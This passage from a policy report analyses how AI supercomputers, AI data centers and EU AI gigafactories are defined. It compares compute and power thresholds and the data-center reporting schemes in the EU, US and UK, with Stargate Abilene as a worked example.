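But use is hard to observe, and "primarily" is ambiguous without a measure. Suppose a cloud site has 60 MW of ordinary servers and 40 MW of AI servers. Most of its power goes to ordinary computing, but the AI chips probably account for nearly all of its operations per second and most of its hardware cost. Executive Order 14141 did not specify whether to use power, operations per second or hardware cost as the measure.

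The mix of AI and other work in a data center can also change without any visible sign. Pilz and Heim considered it infeasible to divide the data center industry into AI and non-AI parts, because any data center may host both kinds of work. Sieker describes Google's groups of data centers in Nebraska and Ohio as serving both AI and other high-performance computing. Satellite images of such a site show the cooling equipment but not the software. An official would need the operator's records to determine the mix, and the operator might describe the same work differently depending on whether the label brought a faster permit or a reporting duty.

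### By capability

Executive Order 14141 also defined a narrower term, "frontier AI data center", as an AI data center that could develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in either performance or the computing used to develop it. The order told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could build such data centers. Since the data centers had not been built yet, officials could judge them only by their planned capability.

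Many policies are about who can build the most advanced models, so a definition based on capability fits them most closely. Pilz and colleagues would ideally have included only systems that can efficiently run large training jobs, but they lacked the network data to identify them and used a chip test as a substitute.

The order's wording leaves a lot open, however. If a state-of-the-art model took 90 days to train on all of Colossus 2, and other sites used their chips equally well, the times would be:

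| System | H100-equivalents | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 90 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 98 days |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | About 1 year |
| Colossus 1 when it opened | 100,000 | About 2.7 years |

Abilene clearly passes. Colossus 1 would take a year, and whether that is "reasonable" is debatable. The computing needed for state-of-the-art models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Sieker, so the model could be well behind by the time Colossus 1 finished training it.

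Under the option of matching the best models' performance, by contrast, a site far smaller than Colossus 1 might qualify if its owner's methods were good enough. Sieker notes that Chinese developers have trained very capable models with limited hardware by improving their methods. Officials would therefore have to assess the developer as well as the data center.

Pilz and Heim's 2023 definition of an AI supercomputer is less vague because it names GPT-4 and PaLM as examples of what the machine must be able to train, but it has dated quickly. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and by October 2025 there were 36 such models, according to Epoch AI data that Sieker cites. About 3,250 H100s, which would fill 51 racks at Colossus 1, can perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed. Even if GPT-4 took three times as many operations,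 a cluster with less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's performance could train it in 90 days.

A capability test can also include machines that a chip test leaves out. LineShine, which has only CPUs, would probably fail Pilz and colleagues' chip criteria. But even at a fifth of its HPL-MxP speed, it would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 73 days, so with suitable software it could in principle train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

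### Fixed and moving size thresholds

A term for the largest AI systems also needs a size threshold, whichever test decides what "AI" means. Pilz and colleagues used a threshold that changes over time. A system had to have, on the day it started operating, at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading known AI supercomputer at that time. They measured performance as each system's highest theoretical speed on 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers.

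Applying 1 percent to the leading systems gives these approximate thresholds:

| Date | Leading system | H100-equivalents | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | 3,492 | 35 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 14,566 | 146 |
| June 2024 | Meta's GenAI cluster | 24,576 | 246 |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 11,120 |

The figures up to March 2025 come from Pilz and colleagues and use 16-bit speeds, while the Colossus 2 figure comes from Epoch AI and uses 8-bit speeds.

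A moving threshold limits the term to systems that are large for their time. With a fixed threshold, a dataset that starts in 2019 would have either almost no early entries or many small recent ones. But under this rule a system keeps its status once it has qualified, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s that opened in June 2024 is an AI supercomputer, while an identical one that opened in March 2025 is not.

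One company can also raise the threshold for everyone else. The threshold rose about eightfold between June 2024 and March 2025, mostly because of xAI's purchases. A company planning a cluster of 1,500 H100s in mid-2024 could not have known whether the cluster would count when finished. If a larger system exists but is secret, the threshold is too low.

Epoch AI later kept the moving rule only for the years it had studied systematically. For clusters from before 2017, its documentation sets a fixed minimum of 10¹⁶ operations per second in any number format. For those after 2024, the minimum is the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, which was 1 percent of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. A cluster of 1,500 H100s that opened in March 2025 therefore met the later minimum but not the paper's. By late 2026, 1,000 H100s had less than 0.1 percent of Colossus 2's performance.

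Fixed thresholds are easier to comply with, which matters more in law than in research, but they go out of date. The US threshold of October 2023, equivalent to about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit speeds, was more than twice the size of the leading system in June 2024, but Colossus 2 is now 22 times as large as the threshold.

### How 825 entries became 470

Pilz and colleagues' dataset had 825 entries, but they based their main analysis on 470:

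| Reason for exclusion | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Below the performance threshold | 85 | 740 |
| Other reasons, such as unsuitable chips | 14 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single cluster | 36 | 598 |
| Existence less than "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned but not operating by March 2025 | 113 | 470 |

Of the 355 exclusions, only 99 were for failing the size threshold, the chip criteria or similar requirements. Most of the others were made because a system might not exist, might not exist yet or might already be on the list under another name. Pilz and colleagues tried to mark an entry as a possible duplicate only if they thought the chance was above 25 percent, so some of the 92 entries marked this way are probably separate machines.

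The paper's headline figure of "500 AI supercomputers" refers to 501 systems from 2019 onwards, including duplicates, planned systems and other doubtful entries. Without those entries, 389 systems remain from that period. These and 81 older systems make up the 470.

The planned systems would have more chips than their number suggests, with about 920,000 H100s, compared with about 830,000 H100s and H200s in the systems confirmed as operating. Including the planned systems in a total could therefore more than double it.

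Terminology also affected which systems got into the dataset. Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster", in successive 12-day periods from 2019 to 2025. The searches found more than 20,000 web pages, from which a language model extracted about 2,500 possible systems. They also used other sources, including the Top500 and Epoch AI's list of notable models, but a machine that its company described only as a "data center" was harder to find. None of the search phrases mentioned TPUs, although Google's secrecy is probably the main reason the dataset covers so few of them.

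### From "AI Supercomputers" to "Frontier Data Centers"

According to the dataset's page, Epoch AI renamed it from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters" to reflect its broad coverage, which includes many clusters that do work unrelated to AI and some that lack the network the most demanding AI work needs.

The new name therefore no longer implied that the machines do AI work or that they are supercomputers. This answered the objection about scientific machines without removing them from the dataset. But "GPU" is too narrow, because the dataset also includes TPUs. Pilz and Heim's term "AI compute cluster" would have covered TPUs, but it would again have implied that the machines do AI work.

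Epoch AI reserves "AI supercomputer" for a subset of GPU clusters but describes that subset in two ways. The dataset's documentation refers to clusters whose chips have high-bandwidth links, while its web page refers to systems used to train or run neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. A GPU cluster with high-bandwidth links that was used only for scientific work without AI would fit only the first description.

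A database called "Frontier Data Centers" has since replaced the dataset. The term "data center" does not imply that the chips work together, so it suits a database built largely from satellite images and permits. The database has more detail on each site but covers only 96 sites, compared with more than 500 clusters in the old dataset. A university's cluster of 2,000 H100s would belong in the old dataset but is far too small to be among the largest data centers.

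The new name is also close to the US government's former term "frontier AI data center", but the criteria differ. Epoch AI's database focuses on the largest sites with AI chips. The executive order required that a site be used mainly for AI and be able to develop a state-of-the-art model. A large site that only runs finished models, on a network too slow for training, could be in Epoch AI's database without meeting the order's definition.

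### "AI factory" and "AI gigafactory"

Companies use "AI factory" loosely for large AI data centers, but in the EU it is a legal term. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29*, defines an AI factory as a "centralised or distributed entity" that provides AI supercomputing services. It can use either an AI-optimised supercomputer or the AI section of a larger supercomputer. An AI-optimised supercomputer is one "designed primarily for" training large general-purpose models and new AI applications.

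Each of the EU's 19 AI factories is therefore an organisation with a machine rather than a type of building, and the machine need not be new. According to a brief by interface on AI factories, some host sites wanted a new AI-optimised supercomputer, while others wanted to upgrade one they already had. A definition based on design also differs from one based on use. Under a design-based definition, the classification stays the same when the work changes, but it depends on what the designers intended.

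JUPITER, in Germany, is called both an AI factory and a supercomputer. It is the most powerful AI factory, with computing performance equal to about 24,000 H100s. It is also among the ten fastest machines on the Top500, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries fund supercomputers.

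*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), which is in force, made "AI gigafactory" a legal term in January 2026. It defines an AI gigafactory as a state-of-the-art, large-scale facility that can handle "very large AI models" from development to large-scale inference. The facility must provide AI-optimised computing, storage and networking, along with secure access for cloud users and specialised support. Its energy and water systems must be environmentally sustainable.

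This definition combines a capability test with policy conditions. Colossus 2 is easily large enough, but it might have failed the environmental condition in May 2026 because it relied on gas turbines. A company's private cluster with no outside users might fail the cloud access condition. Two sites with identical hardware could therefore get different labels, which makes the term unsuitable for counting large AI sites around the world.

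The final regulation's definition does not specify a number of chips. Parliament had voted for a definition with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors (European Parliament, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*, 2025). The regulation's introduction gives only a relative size, at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories.

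The number appears instead in the tender documents, where officials can change it without amending the law. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents for a moderate-size gigafactory (about 3.1 times JUPITER's performance) and 100,000 for a larger one (about 4.2 times). The H100 is only the unit of measurement, and bidders are expected to use newer chips.

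Parliament's proposal counts processors, while the tender counts H100 equivalents. By theoretical 8-bit speed, about 11,400 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs equal 100,000 H100s. By that conversion, they would be enough for a larger gigafactory under the tender but far short of the 100,000 processors in Parliament's proposal. The tender has its own method for comparing chips, so the exact number could differ. At 2.5 kW per GPU, such a site would need only about 28 MW of IT power, so a gigafactory need not use a gigawatt.

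A gigafactory can also have several sites, even in different countries, if they operate as one technical system under one management. At least one site has to reach the minimum size on its own, so a group of small data centers cannot qualify by adding up their chips.

However, the size requirement takes effect in stages. Agence Europe reports that a larger gigafactory needs only 40,000 of its 100,000 processors in the first phase. A site could therefore start operating as an "AI gigafactory" with about 1.7 times JUPITER's performance.

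No EU gigafactory exists yet. The programme allows for up to four medium-scale and three large-scale ones, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Bidding for the large-scale ones closed on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU has extended the deadline for the medium-scale ones to February 2027. The winners should begin operating within 18 months of being selected in early 2027. If the largest AI data center keeps doubling in performance every seven months, it will have around 9 million H100-equivalents by August 2028. A gigafactory with 100,000 would then be just above Pilz and colleagues' 1 percent threshold for an AI supercomputer, and one with 40,000 would be below it.

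Sieker criticised both the name and the plan before the regulation passed. He calls "AI gigafactory" a political term for what the industry calls a GPU cluster, and says people use "AI data centre", "AI supercomputer", "AI cluster" and "GPU cluster" interchangeably. His description fits the hardware, but the legal definition has since added service and environmental requirements that an ordinary GPU cluster need not meet.

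Sieker's larger criticism is that the EU plan treats a shortage of computing as Europe's main problem and neglects demand. Only leading AI developers need enough computing to fill a gigafactory, and Europe has one, Mistral. Of the 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Mistral had trained two and US developers had trained 28. He therefore thinks it would be better for gigafactories to serve many companies, start-ups and researchers with smaller needs.

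The EU has partly responded to the problem of demand. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes public funding as an "anchor customer", because the EU and member states will buy computing time in advance. But Open Future puts the only firm EU commitment, which member states are expected to match, at about €1 billion of a headline investment of €30 billion, so most of the demand would still have to come from elsewhere.

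If Sieker is right, the gigafactories may mostly run small jobs for many customers. They would still legally be AI gigafactories, because the definition requires the capacity to handle very large models but doesn't require anyone to train one there.

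## Reporting duties: what each definition brings in

Labels such as "AI supercomputer" and "AI gigafactory" play no part in the main official schemes for reporting on data centers. Four schemes in the EU, the United States and the UK all use the data center as their unit, whether or not it does AI work. They differ in what counts as one data center, how large it has to be and who has to report it:

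| Scheme | Unit | Smallest size | Who reports | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | One or more structures | 500 kW of installed hardware | Operators | About 770 sites in the first round |
| US energy survey pilots | Dedicated building or part of one | None given | 196 companies, if they choose to | Apparently no published results yet |
| US federal inventory (2019 rules) | Purpose-built, separate space | One rack | 24 federal agencies | 2,596 data centers in late 2019 |
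| UK cyber security bill | Structure or group of structures | 1 MW, or 10 MW for enterprise sites | Operators | Nothing yet, because the bill is not law |

### The EU: 500 kW of installed hardware

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires yearly reports on every data centre whose hardware has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. About 50 servers with eight H100s each would reach that threshold. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the operators' trade association, gives September 2024 as the deadline for the first reports, which covered 2023. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May. Operators report on energy, sustainability, hardware and data traffic, either to a European database or to a national platform.

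In the first reporting round, the European Commission received data on about 770 data centres, roughly 36 percent of those eligible, according to *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR). The 87 percent therefore covers only about a third of eligible sites, and operators with good figures may have been more willing to report them.

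The response rate is also uncertain, because the EU rules don't specify whether a campus is one data centre or several. If the Commission counted eight buildings on a campus separately when it estimated the number of eligible sites, but the operator filed one report for all eight, seven data centres would appear not to have reported.

Uptime Institute (2025), a company that certifies data centers, analysed the Dutch data and found that 27 percent of the facilities reported neither their total energy use nor that of their hardware. These facilities held 48 percent of the reported space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the rest. A national energy total based on such reports would omit the energy used in nearly half of the reported floor space. The number of Dutch data centers that reported was also well below three outside estimates, which range from 184 to 289.

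Operators could legally leave data out of their first reports if they had no systems in 2023 to collect it, as Uptime Institute explains.

Size classes can hide how large the largest sites are, even when operators answer. A survey for the Commission, to which Uptime Institute (2025) responded, puts every site above 10 MW in one class. A site the size of Stargate Abilene, with 824 MW of IT power, would be in the same class as one with 11 MW. The survey also defines a "very small" data centre as 100 to 500 kW, whereas the Commission's 2023 study used 50 to 250 kW. A 300 kW site is therefore "very small" in the survey and "small" in the study.

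The main change under preparation in 2026 is a sustainability rating based on the reported data. The European Commission wants it to allow comparisons between data centres. Comparison is difficult with PUE, one of the reported measures, because the ISO/IEC standard prohibits using it to compare sites. *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls performance standards premature and potentially harmful, and recommends changes to the reporting rules. The Commission's own amendment to those rules was still a draft in July 2026, so the reports due that May fell under the original rules.

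### The US energy survey: 196 companies and at least one site each

The US government is still testing what to ask private operators. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration announced three voluntary pilot surveys (EIA, 2026). Two were online, in Texas and Washington state, and the third used interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency had identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one facility.

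Such a survey can't produce a total, because a company with 20 data centers in Northern Virginia could answer for just one, and the agency would have to guess whether the other 19 were similar. The pilots are meant to show which questions operators can answer, and they can still do that.

In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) broadly defined a data center facility as a dedicated building, or a "delineated" part of one, that primarily houses servers and associated equipment. The definition includes power, cooling and network systems. A rented floor would count, and one tenant's hall in a shared building probably would too. The letter gives no minimum size.

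The questions cover electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, PUE and servers, but each respondent gets only some of them, to save work. EIA might therefore learn one site's PUE and another's floor area but be unable to compare the sites on either measure.

The agency asked for responses to the first pilots by May 2026 and planned a second round in at least three more states. It expected to finish both rounds by 30 September and then develop a mandatory survey, with a period for public comment. By early December it had apparently published neither results nor a proposed mandatory form. The pilot data will not be official statistics. An earlier pilot with 50 data centers drew nine responses.

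The planned survey is less certain than some announcements suggest. The title of *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) presents the requirements as already secured, but the agency states in its letter only that it "currently" plans to develop the survey.

The senators originally asked for mandatory annual reporting by data centers "and other large loads" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The added phrase would help with borderline cases such as a cryptocurrency mine that draws 200 MW, which is a large load whether or not it is a data center.

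### The US government's count of its own data centers

The US government has counted its own data centers for decades, and changes of definition have moved the total by thousands. Most of the figures below come from GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress:

| Date | Federal data centers |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 432 |
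| July 2010 | 2,094 |
| 2013, after a broader definition | About 7,000 |
| August 2016 | 5,607 |
| August 2018 | 5,916 |
| October 2018, by the 2019 definition | 2,727 |
| October 2019 | 2,596 |

*OMB underestimates data center numbers* (Nextgov, 2013) gives the 2013 figure. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory, had extended the definition to data centers of "all shapes and sizes". An official attributed the higher total to the new method and better reporting, not to an increase in the number of data centers.

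In June 2019 OMB narrowed its definition of a data center to a purpose-built, physically separate, dedicated space with at least one rack of computers and its own backup power or cooling. Nextgov's *GAO* (2020) gives a recalculated total of 2,727 data centers for the start of fiscal year 2019 (October 2018). That is 54 percent below the total from two months earlier, and almost all of the difference must be due to the new definition.

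Agencies removed about 4,500 entries from their inventories after the change. This is more than the fall in the total, probably because the inventories also listed data centers that had already closed. GAO found 842 facilities that agencies planned to keep running without reporting them, including 13 with more than 5,000 square feet. The State Department planned to stop reporting two facilities that no longer counted as data centers, though each had at least 10,000 square feet, enough to meet the floor space minimum in some definitions of "hyperscale".

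Whether the narrower definition was a mistake depends on the purpose of the count. OMB wanted agencies to save money by closing and improving data centers, and a converted office with a few servers offers little to save. GAO was also concerned about security, because an attacker could enter a network through any unreported site. It recommended that agencies keep reporting these sites even if the savings targets didn't apply to them, but OMB had not acted on this by 2021. MeriTalk's *GAO OMB data center definition change creates cyber vulnerability* quotes Representative Gerry Connolly's separate objection that agencies should not be able to comply with the law "by redefining what a data center is".

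The change also limited comparisons with earlier years, as GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2020) warned. The definition has since changed again and is now close to the one in Executive Order 14141, which could include even a server closet.

The inventory covers data centers that agencies own and those that others run for them. This may be why the 2021 audit lists two for the housing department and four for the General Services Administration, although both agencies reported owning none.

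### The UK: 1 MW or 10 MW of available power

The UK has no comparable duty yet. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate larger data centres as essential services, under the communications regulator Ofcom. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

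The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), in its original text, defines a data centre as a physical structure with an area for IT equipment and supporting infrastructure. The structure can be part of a building or a group of structures. The threshold is a "rated IT load" of 1 MW, or 10 MW for an enterprise data centre, meaning one whose sole purpose is to serve the organisation that owns or manages it.

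The bill defines the rated IT load as the maximum power available for the hardware. The UK government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, describes it as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation. These definitions can give different results for a colocation building that can supply 1.5 MW but so far holds 0.4 MW of servers. The building is above the threshold under the bill's definition, which would prevail, but arguably below it under the factsheet's. The same building would normally be exempt from reporting in the EU, even though the threshold there is half as high, because the EU counts installed hardware.

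The government expected the rules to cover around 182 third-party data centres and 64 operators, plus a much smaller number of enterprise sites, according to Morgan Lewis' *New UK cybersecurity measures for data centers and managed service providers* (2025). Other counts of UK data centres are much higher: *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, from Parliament's science office, POST, gives around 450 "large" ones, and The Week's *How the UK became a data centre hub* cites 523. Official business statistics can't resolve the difference because UK data centres have no industrial classification of their own, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026).

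Campuses make the UK number ambiguous too. Clark and colleagues describe a planned campus in Blyth, Northumberland, that could house up to 10 data centres. The bill would let Ofcom treat the data centres as a single group of structures, but doesn't specify when Ofcom should do so.

A capacity threshold may also miss small but critical sites. In the committee debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026), an MP objected that "capacity is not the same as criticality". The minister replied that the bill's separate rules for critical suppliers would partly cover important data centres below the threshold. The government's factsheet describes how two data centres serving a hospital trust failed in a heatwave in July 2022, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. If the trust ran them for its own use, the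 10 MW threshold would apply, and hospital server rooms are unlikely to be that large.

At first, operators would have to give Ofcom only their name, address, contacts and similar details. Ofcom could demand more, and ministers could add to the list later. The initial register would therefore show who runs the larger data centres, but not how much power or computing capacity those centres have.

### Stargate Abilene under eleven definitions

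The definitions give very different results for a single campus such as Stargate Abilene, which has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the campus can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, 20 times the threshold for clusters in the 2023 US Executive Order 14110.

| Definition | Data centers | Clusters | Does it cover Abilene? | What public data can't settle |
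|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 1 to 8 | No count | It would in the EU | Whether the operator would file one report or eight |
| US energy survey pilots | 1 to 8 | No count | Eligible, as it is in Texas | Whether any company answered for this site |
| US federal inventory | 0 | No count | No, it is a private site | Whether any part runs on an agency's behalf |
| UK bill | 1 to 8 | No count | It would in the UK, if the bill passes | Which company would be the operator |
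| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | It would have | Whether fast links join the buildings |
| 2024 Commerce proposal (not finalised) | No count | 1 to 8 on most readings | It would have on most readings | The speed of each link |
| Executive Order 14141 (revoked) | 1 to 8 | No count | Yes, as a "frontier AI data center" | Little that affects the result |
| US export rules | No count | At least 1 "supercomputer" | It meets the definition, but the controls concern China | How many systems it forms |
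| MIRI's draft treaty | No count | 1 to 8 | It would | Whether a campus is one place |
| Pilz and colleagues' campus rule | No count | 1 | It meets the size threshold | Whether one network joins the buildings |
| Epoch AI's data center directory | 1 | No count | Yes | The exact number of chips |

For a site this large, the missing information affects how many clusters or data centers the site counts as, but rarely whether the reporting duties apply. Each building can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so all eight would exceed the 2023 threshold even as separate clusters. They would still exceed it with 16-bit numbers, at about 1.3 × 10²⁰ each. Each building's 103 MW of IT power is more than 200 times the EU threshold and ten times the higher of the two UK thresholds.

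The definition matters more for smaller campuses. In the earlier example, two halls exceed the 2023 threshold only if they count as one cluster. Similarly, four neighbouring buildings with 400 kW of hardware each exceed the EU power threshold if they count as one data centre, but all four are exempt if they count separately.

### Double counting, gaps and incomparable totals

A survey of companies that "operate" data centers could reach both Crusoe, which operates the buildings at Abilene, and Oracle, which operates the servers. If both reported the whole site and nobody checked for matching addresses, the national total would be 824 MW too high. That is more than 5 percent of the IT power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's directory.

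The UK bill could count the same power twice because part of a building can be a data centre. Suppose a landlord has a 20 MW building, and a bank leases and manages a 12 MW hall in it solely for its own work. The landlord is above the 1 MW threshold, and the bank's hall is arguably above the 10 MW threshold. Adding their rated loads would give 32 MW, although the building can supply only 20 MW.

Gaps arise when a company has to report information that another company holds. An EU colocation operator has to report on hardware and data traffic, but its customers own the servers and may not share the figures. When the rules cover clusters, the missing information may be about the building. Executive Order 14110 would probably have required a report from Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene but may not know the buildings' total energy use. The 2024 Commerce proposal also covered large training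 runs, so OpenAI, as the user, might have had to report work on the same machines. Without a common site name or address, an official could not easily combine the reports on the site's power, chips and training runs.

Totals from different schemes are not comparable, even when each is correct. The EU's 770 reports cover sites with at least 500 kW of installed hardware, the UK's expected 182 sites have at least 1 MW of available power, and the US federal inventory includes rooms with a single rack. The US government's 2,596 data centers therefore do not necessarily have far more computing than the UK's 182. The 2021 audit cites an estimate that electricity for all federal servers and data centers cost about $450 million a year in 2007. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is an average of about 640 MW, which is probably less than Abilene alone uses.

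Capacity figures are also hard to compare because they can refer to either IT power or facility power. Clark and colleagues put the UK's total data centre capacity at about 2 GW. Abilene's capacity is 41 percent of this if the 2 GW is IT power, and 59 percent if it is facility power.

### What reporting costs operators

Operators object to reporting because it takes work and discloses information they want to keep secret. According to EUDCA (2024), industry representatives complained when the EU scheme began that some of the required data, such as data traffic, were technically impossible to measure. This objection is strong for colocation, where the operator doesn't control the servers, but weak for total electricity use, which is metered and billed at a site of any size.

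Operators care more about keeping some facts secret than others. EU law requires the Commission to keep each data centre's figures confidential, and Uptime Institute (2025) reports that the Commission reaffirmed this in February 2025. In the UK committee debate, an MP asked whether reporting incidents quickly could conflict with a data centre's confidentiality promises to its customers. The minister answered that the first notification requires much less than the full one. Under the bill, operators would have to submit the first notification within 24 hours and the full one within 72 hours. They would also have to inform customers whom an incident had probably harmed.

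The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren reports that contracts between data centers and utilities in the United States are often confidential, and that landowners and local officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Satellite images and permits already reveal roughly how much power the largest sites can draw, so this secrecy protects less than it seems to. The number of chips, the customers and how heavily they use the machines are more sensitive, because competitors can't see them in photographs.

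Publishing only totals doesn't always keep each operator's figures confidential. In a small country with two large operators, each could subtract its own figure from the national total and learn the other's. Totals also prevent outsiders from checking whether a site was counted twice, or whether a campus was counted as one data center or eight, so only the agency that holds the individual reports can check.

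Poor data also cause problems, though mostly for other people. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a policy paper that calls for mandatory US reporting, argues that uncertainty about demand forces grid operators into cautious, expensive plans, which can raise consumers' bills. Researchers also have too little primary data. ARI cites estimates of the energy used by one language model query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

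On balance, the operators' objections justify limiting what a scheme asks for and publishes, but they don't justify leaving the reporting unit vague. An operator already knows which buildings a report covers and whether its megawatts include cooling, so stating both would take almost no effort and reveal little about customers. Measuring every tenant's traffic is expensive and helps little with counting data centers.

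## Why there is no common vocabulary, and how one could be agreed

An expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried to define "AI compute" between April 2021 and April 2022. It held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey, but found no standard definition, according to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). Pilz and Heim came to a similar conclusion about data center terms, also in 2023.

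People commonly give four explanations for the lack of a shared vocabulary: each profession defines a different object, the boundaries are gradual, hardware changes too fast, and companies benefit from secrecy or vagueness. Each has some evidence behind it, but none explains the whole problem.

### Different professions, different objects

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2026), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, uses the term "computational loads" for AI training, cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centers together. Grid operators care about how a site draws power. Omaar and Pasricha (2026), in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, explain that AI work can cause fast swings in demand that the grid was not designed for. A large cryptocurrency mine may therefore concern a grid operator as much as an AI data center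 does, while an official who monitors AI training has no interest in the mine.

The OECD group focused instead on AI compute. Its working definition covers the layers of hardware and software that support specialised AI work efficiently. These range from large clusters to laptops, so the term describes neither a site nor a machine.

This explains why there are so many terms, but not why one term has several meanings. "Computational load" and "AI compute" don't conflict, because nobody would confuse them. The harder cases arise when people with similar purposes use the same term differently. For example, two US government texts on AI policy give "AI infrastructure" different meanings. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress and the public, defines it as the hardware and software needed to develop, run and manage AI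 systems. Executive Order 14141 used it for AI data centers together with power plants and transmission lines.

### Gradual boundaries and changing hardware

Pilz and Heim are right that no natural line separates a cluster from a supercomputer, or a small data center from a large one. But regulators often set thresholds without a natural line to follow, as NERC has done in its proposals for computational loads. In April 2026, its draft criteria for registering these loads started at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts, with at least 1 MW of computing, according to a presentation by Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas. By October, NERC's proposed standards applied to loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026).

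Many of the disagreements also don't involve gradual boundaries. For example, people disagree about whether a megawatt figure includes cooling, whether a speed figure assumes sparsity, and whether a "GPU" is a package or a die. Each of these questions has only a few possible answers, so a committee could settle it quickly.

Changes in hardware mostly make thresholds obsolete, rather than definitions. A cluster of 1,000 H100s was large in 2024 and is small now, but "1,000 H100s" still means the same thing. Units based on products are less stable. Nvidia, for example, twice changed how it counted GPUs. The OECD group found it impossible to define a single unit for all AI compute, but it attributed this to the complexity of the hardware and software, not the pace of change.

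### Secrecy and vagueness

The best-documented case of secrecy is in the EU. In December 2023, a draft of the EU's reporting rules for data centres provided for publishing the data "in aggregated form". Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then each proposed the same new article, which would make all information on individual data centres confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that the final text of March 2024 included the article almost word for word. The European Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

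However, this is evidence that companies wanted secrecy, not that they wanted vague terms. The EU rules define PUE and installed power in detail, and operators have to report figures that fit those definitions, but the public can't see the figures.

Secrecy makes vague language last longer. Without official figures for each site, outsiders depend on announcements, in which the company chooses the unit. Oracle benefited from that choice when it called its cluster "zettascale". But the industry has also created precise measures, such as PUE, when they were useful to it.

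### What happened when a regulator set a deadline

Judging by the grid standards, a simpler cause is that usually nobody has had to agree on definitions. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computational loads, along with any definitions they needed, by 31 December (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation for the Texas grid operator). NERC filed its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), about seven months after its first draft criteria.

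The deadline wasn't NERC's only reason to file. According to the order by FERC (2026), NERC already intended to file by the end of the year because electricity demand was growing so fast. A deadline also doesn't guarantee a single text. The grid operator PJM sent FERC a separate proposal in the same month.

The Commerce Department briefly had a similar mandate, under Executive Order 14110, to define large AI compute clusters. Since President Trump revoked the order, no US agency has had the same reason to finish that definition.

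### What the existing attempts define and omit

Several organisations have produced parts of a vocabulary:

| Attempt | What it describes | What it defines or records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCC glossary, October 2026 | Terms for Congress | Data centers, AI infrastructure, compute, interconnect, hyperscaler, server racks | Compute cluster, supercomputer, campus, PUE, megawatts |
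| OECD blueprint, 2023 | Countries | AI compute, national AI compute capacity | A unit of measurement, the boundary of a site |
| ISO/IEC standards on data centres and PUE | Data centres | The data centre, its energy use and how to measure it | Clusters, chip counts, operations per second |
| NERC's proposed terms, 2026 | Grid connections | Owner, operator and site of a computational load | Separate owners for buildings and chips |
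| Epoch AI's directory, 2026 | AI data centers | Power, performance, chips, hardware owner, user | Network speed, building operator |

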